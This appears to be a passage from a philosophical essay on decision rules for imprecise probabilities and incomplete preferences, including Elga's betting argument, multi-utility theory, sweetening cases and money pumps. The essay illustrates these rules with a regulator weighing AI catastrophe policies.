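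Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes a similar complaint about the midpoint rule, which tells people to bet as if their credence were at the centre of its range. If the evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is odd for it to support paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that the midpoint rule is even worse, because someone who follows it may bet in ways that no precise credence allows. Suppose a credal set has three members. One gives event X a probability of 0.4 and event Y a probability of 0, another gives X 0 and Y 0.4, and the last gives both 0. If X and Y cannot both happen, the probability of "X or Y" also ranges from 0 to 0.4, so all three midpoints are 0.2. Someone who uses these midpoints as prices will pay $20 each for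 $100 tickets on X and on Y, sell a $100 ticket on "X or Y" for $20, and lose $20 whatever happens.

Elga's complaint about exact prices is weaker against maximin, because no single value of p fits all the choices of a person who follows it. That person acts as if p were 0.10 when deciding whether to prevent the catastrophe, but would act as if it were 0.001 when deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays if the catastrophe happens.

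Mogensen and Thorstad raise a different objection, which is that maximin and the Hurwicz rule ignore everything between the extremes. This doesn't affect the regulator, because each option's expected value is linear in p, so the values at the two ends determine the rest. But when several things are uncertain at once, two climate policies might have the same lowest and highest expected values even though one does far better under almost every other probability function in the set. Both rules would still treat the policies as equally good.

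### Looking for a good-enough result

Robust satisficing takes the middle of the set into account. It comes from researchers in engineering and policy analysis who have to plan decades ahead. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend it as a standard of rational choice in *What Makes A Good Decision?*. They argue that people should ask what outcome would be good enough, then look for the option that produces such an outcome under the widest range of circumstances.

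Mogensen and Thorstad examine a version that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation. In one study, David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a mix of the two. They built a computer model of how people and firms use energy, used 1,611 combinations of plausible assumptions to represent possible futures, and measured how far each policy fell short of the best one in each future. They also mapped which policy performed best under different probabilities. The mix was preferable when severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.

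Mogensen and Thorstad apply the idea to a credal set by analogy with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. An option counts as approved by a probability function if its expected value under that function is satisfactory, and the option approved by the largest share of functions wins. Suppose the regulator can accept an expected loss of up to 50 units. Doing nothing is acceptable if p is at most 0.05, the light measure if p is at most about 0.051, and the strict measure if p is at most 0.06, so the strict measure wins.

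The result depends on the limit, and a stricter limit can favour doing less. A regulator who could accept a loss of only 30 units would find doing nothing acceptable up to p = 0.03, the light measure up to 0.024 and the strict measure up to 0.02, and so would do nothing. The rule counts how often an option exceeds the limit but not by how much, which is a serious defect when the risk is a catastrophe. It ignores the 30 units that the strict measure would save if p were 0.10.

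Martin Starr proposed in 1966 that people choose the option that is best under the largest share of the probabilities in the set. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this rule as an alternative to settling for an "acceptable" option, but object that it is prone to vote-splitting. If shares are measured by length, the strict measure is best in about 61% of the regulator's range. Suppose the regulator could also choose a severe measure that costs 37.5 units and removes three quarters of the risk. The severe measure would be best at probabilities above 0.07, or about 30% of the range. The strict measure would be best in another 30%, and doing nothing in 39%. Under Starr's rule, the regulator would now do nothing because a further safety measure had become available. Under robust satisficing with a limit of 50, the regulator would still choose the strict measure.

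Starr's rule also needs a way to measure shares of the range. If we measure by orders of magnitude instead of length, doing nothing is best in 80% of the original range. The regulator who sets a limit of 50 avoids this problem, since each acceptable range starts at 0.001 and the longest one contains the others. Usually the acceptable ranges will not nest like this, and robust satisficing will need weights too. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such weights are really probabilities, which could be used to average the set into the single credence that the method was supposed to do without. They suggest replying that the weights are not probabilities because no member of the set is uniquely correct, but they are unsure how persuasive this is. The reply is available to someone who agrees with Joyce that the whole set is the right response to the evidence, but not to the many policy analysts who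 describe the probabilities as unknown, since that implies there is a correct one to find.

### Does a choice reveal a probability?

Someone might object that all these rules are irrelevant because the regulator has to act, and doing nothing is one of the actions. A regulator who imposes the strict measure acts as if their credence were at least 0.04, and one who does nothing acts as if it were at most 0.04. On a behaviourist view, which identifies people's preferences with their choices, there is nothing more to find out, so the regulator has a probability after all and would do better to think about it openly.

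Kaplan replies that the same choice can come from different states of mind. Someone indifferent between two options has judged them equally good, while someone undecided has made no such judgement, even if circumstances force them to take one. Joyce adds that a choice reveals what a person wants only in some circumstances, which we cannot identify without knowing something about the person's mind. If the regulator imposed the strict measure because of a coin toss or a minister's orders, we cannot tell from that choice whether p is above 0.04. Joyce also points out that we often explain a choice by citing the preference behind it, which would explain nothing if the preference were just the choice itself.

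Some behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the behaviourist's inference from choices to probabilities. A regulator who chose the light measure would reveal no probability, since that measure is not the best option under any. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, describes a bookmaker who offers two tickets on whether it will rain in London on a distant New Year's Day. Each pays $1 if it rains, and one costs 50 cents and the other 51 cents. At ten o'clock a customer buys both on a whim. The betting slips blow away, and at five past ten the bookmaker offers the same tickets again. Mahtani thinks that a customer with an imprecise credence might now refuse both. If choices revealed credences, the customer's credence in rain would have been at least 0.51 at ten o'clock and at most 0.5 five minutes later, with no new evidence about the weather.

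But this instability can waste money. Suppose a regulator buys one safety measure for 20 units and later turns down another that would have prevented the same expected loss for 15. Each decision is permissible under some probability in the range, but together they cost the regulator 5 units more than the reverse choices would have, for the same protection. No precise credence supports both decisions, which suggests that a person needs a precise credence to avoid such waste.

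### Elga's two bets

Elga turns this thought into an argument that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. Let H be some proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers these bets one after the other:

| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

The customer knows in advance that both offers are coming, values every dollar equally, and will not change their mind about H between the offers. Elga's main premise is that a rational customer will accept at least one bet, since accepting both guarantees them $5 more than refusing both.

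Anyone with a precise credence x in H will accept at least one of the bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, which is positive if x is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars, which is positive if x is above 0.4. Every x from 0 to 1 meets at least one of these conditions. Suppose instead that the customer's credence is imprecise and runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Both maximality and E-admissibility permit the customer to refuse A and then refuse B.

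A defender of imprecision could look for a rule that leaves single choices open but still forbids refusing both bets. Elga considers three ways to do this and rejects each:

- Refusing A could narrow the customer's credence to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that B looks attractive. But then someone who put on a raincoat on a whim would have to become confident of rain, although the choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.
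- The customer could plan, on refusing A, to accept B. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. If B is the only bet on offer, she may refuse it. If she has already refused A, B has exactly the same consequences for her as before, so Elga sees no reason why she should now have to accept it.
- Each refusal could be rational although the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga replies that this again makes different demands on Sally in two situations that are alike in every way she cares about.

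The planning proposal is stronger than Elga allows. Resolute choice theorists hold that people who stick to their plans often do better by their own standards, and Sally would be one of them. Elga replies that unless she dislikes breaking a plan, "don't break plans" is no better a rule than "don't break mirrors". But breaking her plan, unlike breaking a mirror, would cost Sally $5.

Even if Elga is right, his argument does not tell the regulator which number to use, since he allows that more than one precise credence may be rational on the same evidence. His argument would remove one objection to the expected-value case for preventing an AI catastrophe, but it gives that case little positive support. *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Elga's argument and uses it in this way, to set aside an argument, based on imprecise credences, that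 altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another.

### Answers to Elga

Chandler's answer is that at least one established rule passes the test. A customer who follows maximin would refuse either bet if it were the only one on offer. But this customer knows that B will follow A, and can work backwards from the second choice:

1. If the customer has accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a lowest expected value of −$5. The customer will accept B.
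2. If the customer has refused A, accepting B has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it guarantees $0. The customer will refuse B.
3. Accepting A therefore leads to a certain $5 and refusing it to $0, so the customer accepts A and then B.

Chandler proves that this works for any credal set if customers know their own credences, remember their first choice, and are sure that they will stay rational and keep the same view of H. Elga accepts the point in the errata and credits the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and others with it, but notes that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid useful information, as in the case of White's coin. The proof does not extend to E-admissibility or maximality, because those rules leave the choice about B open, so customers cannot predict it and may refuse both bets.

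Mahtani thinks that nobody with an imprecise credence can use Chandler's solution, because such people decide on a whim, as the rain tickets illustrate, and so cannot foresee what they will do about B. If their betting were as regular as maximin requires, Mahtani says, we would have no reason to call their credences imprecise. This seems true of someone betting casually on the weather, but it is less convincing for a regulator who has publicly adopted maximin and must justify each decision by it. Levi and Joyce's reason for imprecision was the state of the evidence, and following a fixed rule does not improve the evidence.

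Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. They defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and add that maximin gives counterintuitive advice in other cases. If Elga's argument worked, they say, a similar one would show that any two goods can be compared, which is hard to believe. A person who cannot rank two careers can also make a series of choices that are each reasonable and end up worse off than necessary.

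Chandler explains why Elga's premise needs more defence than it gets. Uncontroversially, nobody should choose an option when an alternative is better whatever happens. But Elga's customer never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither, because they decide about A and then about B. If the bookmaker offered all four combinations at once, maximality and E-admissibility would both rule out refusing both bets, because taking both is better by $5 under every probability function. A regulator can often choose this way by considering a year's safety measures as a package instead of one at a time. That would also have prevented the mistake of paying 20 units for protection that was available for 15. It works only if the regulator, like Elga's customer, knows the options in advance.

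Sarah Moss (2015) changes the account of the person instead of the decision rule. On Moss's view, someone with an imprecise credence acts by identifying with one probability function in the set, much as a person in a moral dilemma may act on one of their conflicting values. People can switch to identifying with a different function, but rarely within a few seconds. A customer who identifies with a credence of 0.7 in H will refuse A and accept B. No function in the set supports refusing both bets, so the customer takes at least one without ever having a precise credence.

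Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud reach similar results in different ways. Rinard holds that it is indeterminate whether the customer may refuse A, and likewise for B, because the functions disagree about each. But she holds that refusing both is definitely wrong, because every function counts against it. Sud says people should avoid any first step that could lead to a sequence no function supports. Refusing A could lead to refusing both, so the customer must accept A. This seems too strict, since refusing A and accepting B is the best plan under every function that gives H more than 0.6.

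Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, shows that these three solutions rule out a popular pair of choices. Someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, puts it back and draws again. Before either draw, a person chooses between bets I and II on the first ball, then between III and IV on the second. Most people choose I and IV, but no single probability function supports both choices. Someone who identifies with one function throughout, as Moss recommends, therefore cannot strictly prefer both. Rinard's view makes the pair definitely wrong, and Sud's also excludes it, whereas maximin requires it. The three theories exclude the pair because they make successive choices fit a single function, which is also how they handle Elga's bets.

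Bradley considers a reply on behalf of the three theories. A person who uses a function that makes red and blue equally likely is indifferent in both choices, so they could pick I and IV without breaking any rule. But if bet II paid slightly more than bet I, it would have the higher expected value under that function, and people with a real aversion to ambiguity would still pick I.

How much this matters depends on why someone adopted a credal set. If they adopted it because Ellsberg's choices seem reasonable, a theory that forbids those choices undermines their reason for having the set. The regulator adopted one because the evidence about AI does not single out a value of p. That reason does not depend on Ellsberg's choices, so the regulator can give them up and use Moss's theory to keep a series of decisions consistent.

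## Incomplete preferences and outcomes that cannot be ranked

The regulator had a range of probabilities but only one figure for the harm, 1,000 units. That might be reasonable if every catastrophe killed everyone and left nothing behind. But an AI catastrophe could also leave people alive under the permanent control of machines, or replace them with machines that build a flourishing civilisation. If the regulator cannot rank these futures, it cannot assign each one a figure for harm.

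### What completeness adds

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that usually justifies such numbers. It concerns lotteries, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. If a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms, some function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a coin flip between p and any lottery r to a coin flip between q and r, and likewise for any other odds. Continuity requires, roughly, that preferences do not jump when probabilities change by a tiny amount.

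Suppose the regulator gives a free human future a utility of 100 and an empty world, with no people and no machines of any value, a utility of 0. The regulator ranks a flourishing AI civilisation without people between the two. To find its utility, the regulator compares it with a lottery that gives the free human future with probability p and the empty world otherwise. The regulator prefers the lottery when p is close to 1 and the AI civilisation when p is close to 0. Completeness means that, for every p in between, the regulator either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Together with the other axioms, it implies that the regulator is indifferent at exactly one p. If that p is 0.4, the AI civilisation has a utility of 40.

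Without completeness, there may be no value of p at which the regulator is indifferent. The regulator might prefer the lottery whenever p is above 0.9, prefer the AI civilisation whenever p is below 0.05, and have no preference in between. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.51 improves the lottery but still does not make the regulator prefer it, so the regulator was not indifferent at 0.5.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person may not always be able to say which of two alternatives they prefer. They thought a theory without completeness was possible and would treat utility as a vector with many dimensions, but they called it "more complicated and less satisfactory" and did not develop it.

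### Sets of utility functions

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) keeps a single utility function. If a person prefers p to q, the function gives p the higher expected utility, and if they are indifferent, it gives both the same. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which needed a stronger continuity assumption or a restriction on the preferences. The larger drawback is that the function ranks all options, even those the person cannot compare. If it gave the AI civilisation a utility of 40, for example, it would rank that outcome against every lottery, and nobody could tell from the function which of those rankings the regulator actually holds.

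Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, preserve the gaps by using a set of utility functions, U. They assume transitivity, independence, a slightly strengthened continuity axiom and a technical condition that any finite list of outcomes meets. They prove that preferences satisfy these assumptions exactly when there is a set U such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

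where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. The person strictly prefers p if, in addition, at least one function ranks p higher. If the functions disagree, the person has no preference and is not indifferent either. In the regulator's set, the functions give the AI civilisation utilities that run from 5 to 90.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences, but the differences between those sets don't matter. For example, adding the average of two functions already in the set leaves the preferences unchanged, because the average ranks one option above another whenever both functions do. Dubra and colleagues note that these sets resemble credal sets, which are used for a person with one utility function and many probability functions. Someone with both incomplete preferences and imprecise credences can use a set of pairs, each with one probability function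 and one utility function, and prefer an option only when it has higher expected utility under every pair.

### Unranked is different from equal

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine someone who can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche, but not both, and who has no preference between the two. The person then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims, so saving the father comes with a small benefit. If the two rescues had been exactly equal in value, this benefit would make saving the father the better choice, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. Yet many people would find it absurd to let the counselling decide.

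Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this attitude insensitivity to mild sweetening. The person prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A itself, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. No single utility function can represent this, because u(A) and u(A+) would both have to equal u(B), yet u(A+) would have to exceed u(A).

Preferences can be incomplete even in minor choices. Bales and colleagues describe someone who cannot decide between bowling and a picnic, and still cannot when the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. They also argue that finite minds cannot hold coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes, so rationality cannot require them. This argument is less convincing because it also applies to transitivity and most other ideals of reasoning. The examples are better evidence, because more time and computing power would not obviously make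 the counselling or the tram fare decisive.

### Where the gaps come from

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurability in this sense violates completeness. Raz called insensitivity to small improvements the "mark of incommensurability", as *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) notes. He thought that refusing to set a price can be part of valuing something properly, as with friendship. Someone who takes the same view of political freedom will not accept any exchange rate between freedom and lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that other authors use the word for a weaker idea, that nobody can say how much better one option is. This does not violate completeness, since a person might be sure that oatmeal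 is a better breakfast than cereal without being able to say by how much.

In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) denies that anything of value is incomparable and argues that there are more ways to compare things than people suppose. Two options can be "on a par", a positive relation alongside better, worse and equal. Chang's best-known argument compares Mozart with a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from a talentless sculptor to Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than the talentless sculptor, and no single small improvement should turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable even with Michelangelo. Yet a slightly better Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo, so the two are not equal. The weak point is the claim about single steps, since similar reasoning leads to the false conclusion that a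 heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

John Broome argues that some options cannot be ranked because "better" is vague. Suppose a banker considers careers as an artist, from miserable to glorious. The miserable ones are worse than banking, the glorious ones are better, and the banker cannot rank those in a zone between them. If careers in that zone were definitely not better than banking, the zone would need a sharp edge where careers become better, and there seems to be no such edge. Broome argues that the edge could not be vague either, because a career there would be definitely not worse than banking and to some degree better, which he thinks is enough to make it better. He concludes that throughout the zone it is indeterminate which career is better. Critics reject the step from "to some degree better" to "better".

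These accounts lead the regulator to the same behaviour when the outcomes are certain, but they differ on what the set of utility functions means. On Broome's account, each function is an acceptable way of making "better" precise, so there is always some complete ranking, though no fact about which one is correct. On Raz's account, there is no such ranking. This difference matters when the regulator chooses between gambles.

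### Can every catastrophe go on one scale?

Suppose the regulator's set contains three utility functions:

| Function | Free human future | People survive without freedom | AI civilisation, no people | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 100 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| u₂ | 100 | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| u₃ | 100 | 40 | 90 | 0 |

The function u₁ gives most weight to human survival, u₂ ranks permanent subjection below extinction, and u₃ gives almost equal weight to human and machine flourishing. All three rank the free human future first and an AI civilisation above an empty world. They differ on whether survival without freedom ranks above an AI civilisation, and even on whether it ranks above an empty world. If the regulator finds each function reasonable and none uniquely correct, the regulator cannot place all four futures on a single scale.

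The regulator, however, has to choose among policies. The next table gives each policy's effect on expected utility, compared with doing nothing:

| Policy | What it changes | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Moves 1 percentage point from the empty world to the free human future | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rules that keep people in charge | Move 1 point from the AI civilisation to the free human future | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
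| Permanent surveillance | Moves 2 points from the empty world to survival without freedom | +1.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Safety research is better than doing nothing under every function, and it does not involve the disputed outcomes. The rules do involve a disputed outcome, and their benefit varies almost tenfold across the functions, but it is positive under all of them. So the regulator should prefer either policy to doing nothing. This conclusion does not extend to surveillance, which is worse than doing nothing under u₂ but better under the others.

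Disagreement about how bad an outcome is therefore matters only when it changes the ranking of the available actions, which depends on what the alternatives are. If the regulator could instead spend the same money on something worth 0.5 under every function, safety research would still be better than that alternative. The rules would now be better than it under u₁ and u₂ but worse under u₃, even though nothing about the AI civilisation or its utilities had changed.

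The example favors safety research, since work that prevents extinction might sometimes lead to subjection instead of freedom. If a share s of the rescued worlds end in subjection, the gain under u₂ falls from 1 to (1 − s) − 0.2s = 1 − 1.2s, which is positive as long as s is below five in six. A regulator who accepts these three functions can therefore support the research without ranking subjection against extinction, provided that more than a sixth of the rescued worlds remain free.

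Larger disagreements arise over whether adding people makes the world better. On one family of views, adding a person with lifetime welfare w changes the world's value by w − c, where c is a "critical level" that a life must exceed to improve the world. Someone who cannot settle on one critical level can use a set of them. If the added person's welfare falls between the lowest and highest levels, the resulting world is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the original. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, prove that a generalised version of this view follows from some basic axioms, a set-of-utilities model, and a condition that links the social ranking to individuals' prospects.

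Suppose that survival would lead to 10¹⁴ future people, each with a welfare of 10, and that the critical level could be anything from 0 to 20. Their existence is then worth between −10¹⁵ and +10¹⁵. The deaths of 8 billion people count against extinction at every critical level, but the future people outnumber them 12,500 to one. Multiplying the future population by a thousand makes the range a thousand times wider, but it still runs from negative to positive. If average welfare were 30 instead, the range would run from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁵, and survival would be better at every critical level. So someone with these values cannot rely on the size of the future population alone, and also needs an argument that the lives in it would be good enough.

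### Opaque sweetening

The regulator's policies in the table all moved probability from one outcome to another. A harder case arises when two gambles offer unranked prizes and one of them is slightly more generous. Hare devised it, and Francis and Gustafsson give a version about careers. Someone has no preference between becoming a lawyer (A) and becoming a poet (B), and a dollar of extra salary (+) makes no difference to that. A fair coin determines the prizes:

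| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The overall chances favour the sweetened gamble. It gives a half chance of each career, as the plain one does, but with an extra dollar in either case. Every utility function in the person's set agrees, because u(A+) is higher than u(A) and u(B+) is higher than u(B), so

½u(B+) + ½u(A+) > ½u(A) + ½u(B)

But comparing the gambles state by state gives no reason to choose the sweetened one. The choice is between A and B+ if the coin lands heads, and between B and A+ if it lands tails, and the person has no preference in either case.

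Hare leans towards requiring the sweetened gamble. One of Hare's arguments is that the dollar is a reason to choose it and that there is no reason on the other side. Bales and colleagues reply that adding up separate reasons in this way can go badly wrong. They imagine a person who has lost everything in a fire and receives a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop:

| Box | Heads | Tails |
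|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit voucher, a suit and $1 | Casual voucher and $1 |
| Left | Casual voucher and a suit | Suit voucher |

Both boxes give a half chance of each voucher and a half chance of a suit, and only the right one adds a dollar. But the person would far prefer casual clothes plus one suit to any other result, and only the left box offers that. This case defeats Hare's argument about separate reasons. It does not affect the argument from overall chances, because that argument compares whole outcomes and the two boxes have different whole outcomes.

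Hare's other argument compares the sweetened gamble with one that gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. That gamble beats the plain one on either result. The sweetened gamble differs from it only in which side of a fair coin goes with which career, and nobody should care about that. Bales and colleagues object that this reasoning is too sensitive to the odds. If a die replaced the coin, the sweetened gamble might give A+ on a six and B+ otherwise, while the plain one gave B on a six and A otherwise. The theory Hare favours would then permit either choice. This doesn't seem to me a problem for the theory, since the plain gamble now offers a much better chance of A. For someone who gave A a utility of 100, B 0 and the sweetening 1, the plain gamble would be worth about 83 and the sweetened one about 18.

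The argument for permitting either choice is that the person would have no preference if they knew how the coin had landed, whichever side was up. It seems odd to require them to have a preference now when they are sure to lose it once they learn how the coin landed. Bales and colleagues turn this into a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is not worse than that of any alternative.

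Francis and Gustafsson answer that people should not always defer to their better-informed selves. Before a coin toss, a person can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. They know that once they knew the result, they would prefer one of the two bets to not betting. Betting can still be irrational, because they do not yet know which bet that is.

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the sweetened gamble. They assume that indifference is transitive and that people can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result. They add that if one prize is better than another in every respect the person cares about, the person does not mind which prize goes with which of two equally likely states. Suppose the prizes are an apple, an orange and poison, and that three states are equally likely:

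| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | apple | orange | poison |
| G₂ | poison | orange | apple |
| G₃ | orange | poison | apple |
| G₄ | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only in where the poison and one of the fruits go, so the person is indifferent between neighbours and therefore between G₁ and G₄. Those two have the same result in state 3 and swap the apple and the orange in the other states, so the person must be indifferent to that swap too, even if they cannot rank the fruits. Likewise, the plain career gamble is exactly as good as one that gives B on heads and A on tails, and the sweetened gamble gives a dollar more than that one whether the coin lands heads or tails.

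*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) gives another reason to reject state-by-state reasoning. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each additional marble equally and each additional matchstick equally, and is neutral about risk, but has no fixed rate of exchange between the two. In one game, she wins or loses four matchsticks on a coin flip. In another, she wins four marbles or loses two on the same flip. The matchstick game is worth nothing on average and the marble game is worth one marble, so she should prefer the marble game. Yet if both games lose on heads and win on tails, she may have no preference between their results whichever way the coin lands. Competitiveness would then permit her to choose the matchstick game.

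This dispute matters to the regulator because almost any large policy on AI could affect which of several unranked futures comes about. Suppose two treaties each have an even chance of leading to a human civilisation or an AI civilisation, and each leads to a human civilisation in exactly the circumstances where the other leads to an AI civilisation. One treaty would also save a thousand lives. If the regulator cannot rank the two civilisations, even when a thousand saved lives are added to one of them, Competitiveness permits choosing the treaty that does not save those lives, while the set-of-utilities rule requires choosing the one that does.

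### Gambles with no preferable prize

The set-of-utilities rule has a surprising consequence of its own. Lederman offers Mira a coin flip that he calls the Hard Game. If a is the value of a matchstick to her and b the value of a marble, its prizes are worth:

- Heads: she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, for a total of 4a − 2b.
- Tails: she loses two matchsticks and gains four marbles, for a total of 4b − 2a.

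Her set includes every pair of positive values for a and b. The heads prize is a loss if b is more than twice a, and the tails prize is a loss if a is more than twice b, so she prefers neither prize to what she already has. But the average of the two totals is a + b, which is positive under every function, so she must prefer the game to keeping what she has.

This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance: a person should prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. Lederman finds the violation bizarre. Given a choice between the two prizes and her current collection, Mira would have no preference, but if a coin picks the prize for her, she has to accept the gamble. She could keep Negative Dominance by giving up independence, and Lederman proves that a fairly strong theory of this kind is consistent. Under that theory,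 one should still prefer the sweetened gamble in Hare's case. But nobody has a good explanation of why independence should fail for someone who is neutral about risk.

Broome's account makes the violation easier to accept. The two totals add up to 2(a + b), so however Mira makes her values precise, at least one prize is better than what she has, though it is indeterminate which one. This explanation is unavailable on Raz's account, in which no complete ranking lies behind the gaps. Francis and Gustafsson offer an explanation that does not depend on vagueness. A job pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays linearly has good reason to take the certain offer because it is better than the coin flip's average in both respects, even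 if they cannot rank it against either package in the coin flip. Similarly, a treaty with an even chance of greatly improving safety while somewhat reducing freedom, or the reverse, can be worth signing although neither result is clearly better than the status quo.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue against incomparability itself. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and consider two lotteries that decide the lives of Ann and Ben:

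| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben is an artist |
| 2 | Ann is a slightly better-paid artist, Ben is an artist | Both are bankers |

Ben has the same chances in both lotteries, and Ann has slightly better ones in lottery 2. A principle the paper calls Personal Good therefore makes lottery 2 seem better overall. But each result of lottery 2 differs from each result of lottery 1 by at least one swap between incomparable lives, so no result of lottery 2 is better than any result of lottery 1. Negative Dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues suggest avoiding the contradiction by denying that the lives were incomparable.

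Replacing "banker" with "never exists" extends the argument to extinction. Lottery 1 then creates exactly one of Ann and Ben, while lottery 2 creates both or neither. Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore give up the range of critical levels and the view that populations of different sizes are always incomparable.

Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that defenders of incomparability can reject Negative Dominance instead, and think this is most natural for those who share Broome's view. They also show that the two principles conflict for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes and no limit on population size, even when every outcome can be ranked, so at least one of the principles has exceptions anyway. The job offer example suggests giving up Negative Dominance. Its appeal comes from the idea that a gamble is only as good as its prizes, but the set-of-utilities rule fits that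 idea too. The rule applies each utility function to the prizes before checking for agreement among the functions, whereas Negative Dominance uses only the comparisons between prizes on which all the functions already agree.

### The money pump

Incomplete preferences also face an argument much like the Dutch book against incoherent credences. Suppose the regulator has negotiated a ban on the largest AI systems (A) and cannot rank it against a licensing scheme (B). A version of the ban with weaker inspections (A−) is worse than the original, but the regulator cannot rank that against licensing either. Other governments then make two offers:

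1. They offer to replace the ban with licensing. The regulator has no preference and may accept.
2. They offer to replace licensing with the weaker ban. Again the regulator has no preference and may accept.

The regulator ends up with a weaker ban after giving up a stronger one it could have kept. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses cases like this to argue that rationality requires completeness, and defends transitivity and independence in a similar way.

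The argument assumes that what is rational at a given stage depends only on the options still available. By the second offer, the original ban is no longer available, so the regulator must compare licensing with the weaker ban as if the original had never been an option. Without this assumption, the regulator could take the earlier choice into account.

Even with it, the regulator's preferences permit the loss but do not force it, since keeping the ban and keeping the licensing scheme are also permissible. To show that the regulator must lose, Gustafsson adds principles of precaution, under which people should avoid a later choice that might leave them worse off and cannot leave them better off. But a regulator who can decline the weaker ban later has little need for such precautions. In their joint paper, Francis and Gustafsson grant that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more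 assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic preferences.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the assumption about separate stages in *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley disputes the claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory because they would otherwise lose out. Thornley points out that the conclusion of a money-pump argument, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, is not a theorem, because it depends on substantive assumptions that may be false. An agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, the regulator who had given up the original ban would refuse the weaker one and keep the licensing scheme, which is not worse than anything the regulator had turned down.

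Gustafsson could object that the policy makes the regulator's choice depend too much on the past. A colleague who had started with licensing could accept the weaker ban, while the regulator must refuse it, although both now face the same two options. Elga made the same complaint about Sally's plan to accept the second bet. The complaint has some force when sticking to a plan means acting against a present preference. The regulator never has to do that, because they do not rank licensing below the weaker ban, so the past only decides between options that their preferences leave unranked.

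Looking back does not prevent every loss. Suppose the other governments will offer licensing in exchange for the ban, and then a ban with stronger inspections (A+) in exchange for licensing. A regulator who refuses the first offer keeps A and misses A+. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposes a rule for comparing whole plans, meant to ensure that an agent never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. The agent considers the plans still open that are acceptable by its present preferences, and avoids any that another available plan would have beaten at an earlier stage. Keeping the ban is worse than trading twice, so a regulator who knows about both offers will not refuse the first. The rule cannot help if the offer of A+ comes as a surprise, but someone with complete preferences who slightly preferred the ban to licensing would miss A+ too.

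A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule still narrows the agent's preferences, only at the start. Once the regulator chooses a plan, it rules out many later choices that seemed open, much as if the regulator had ranked the treaties all along. But a regulator who cannot rank the treaties still differs from an indifferent one in the initial choice. If the choice is between licensing and a ban with slightly stronger inspections, and no further offers will come, the indifferent regulator has to take the ban, while the other may choose either.

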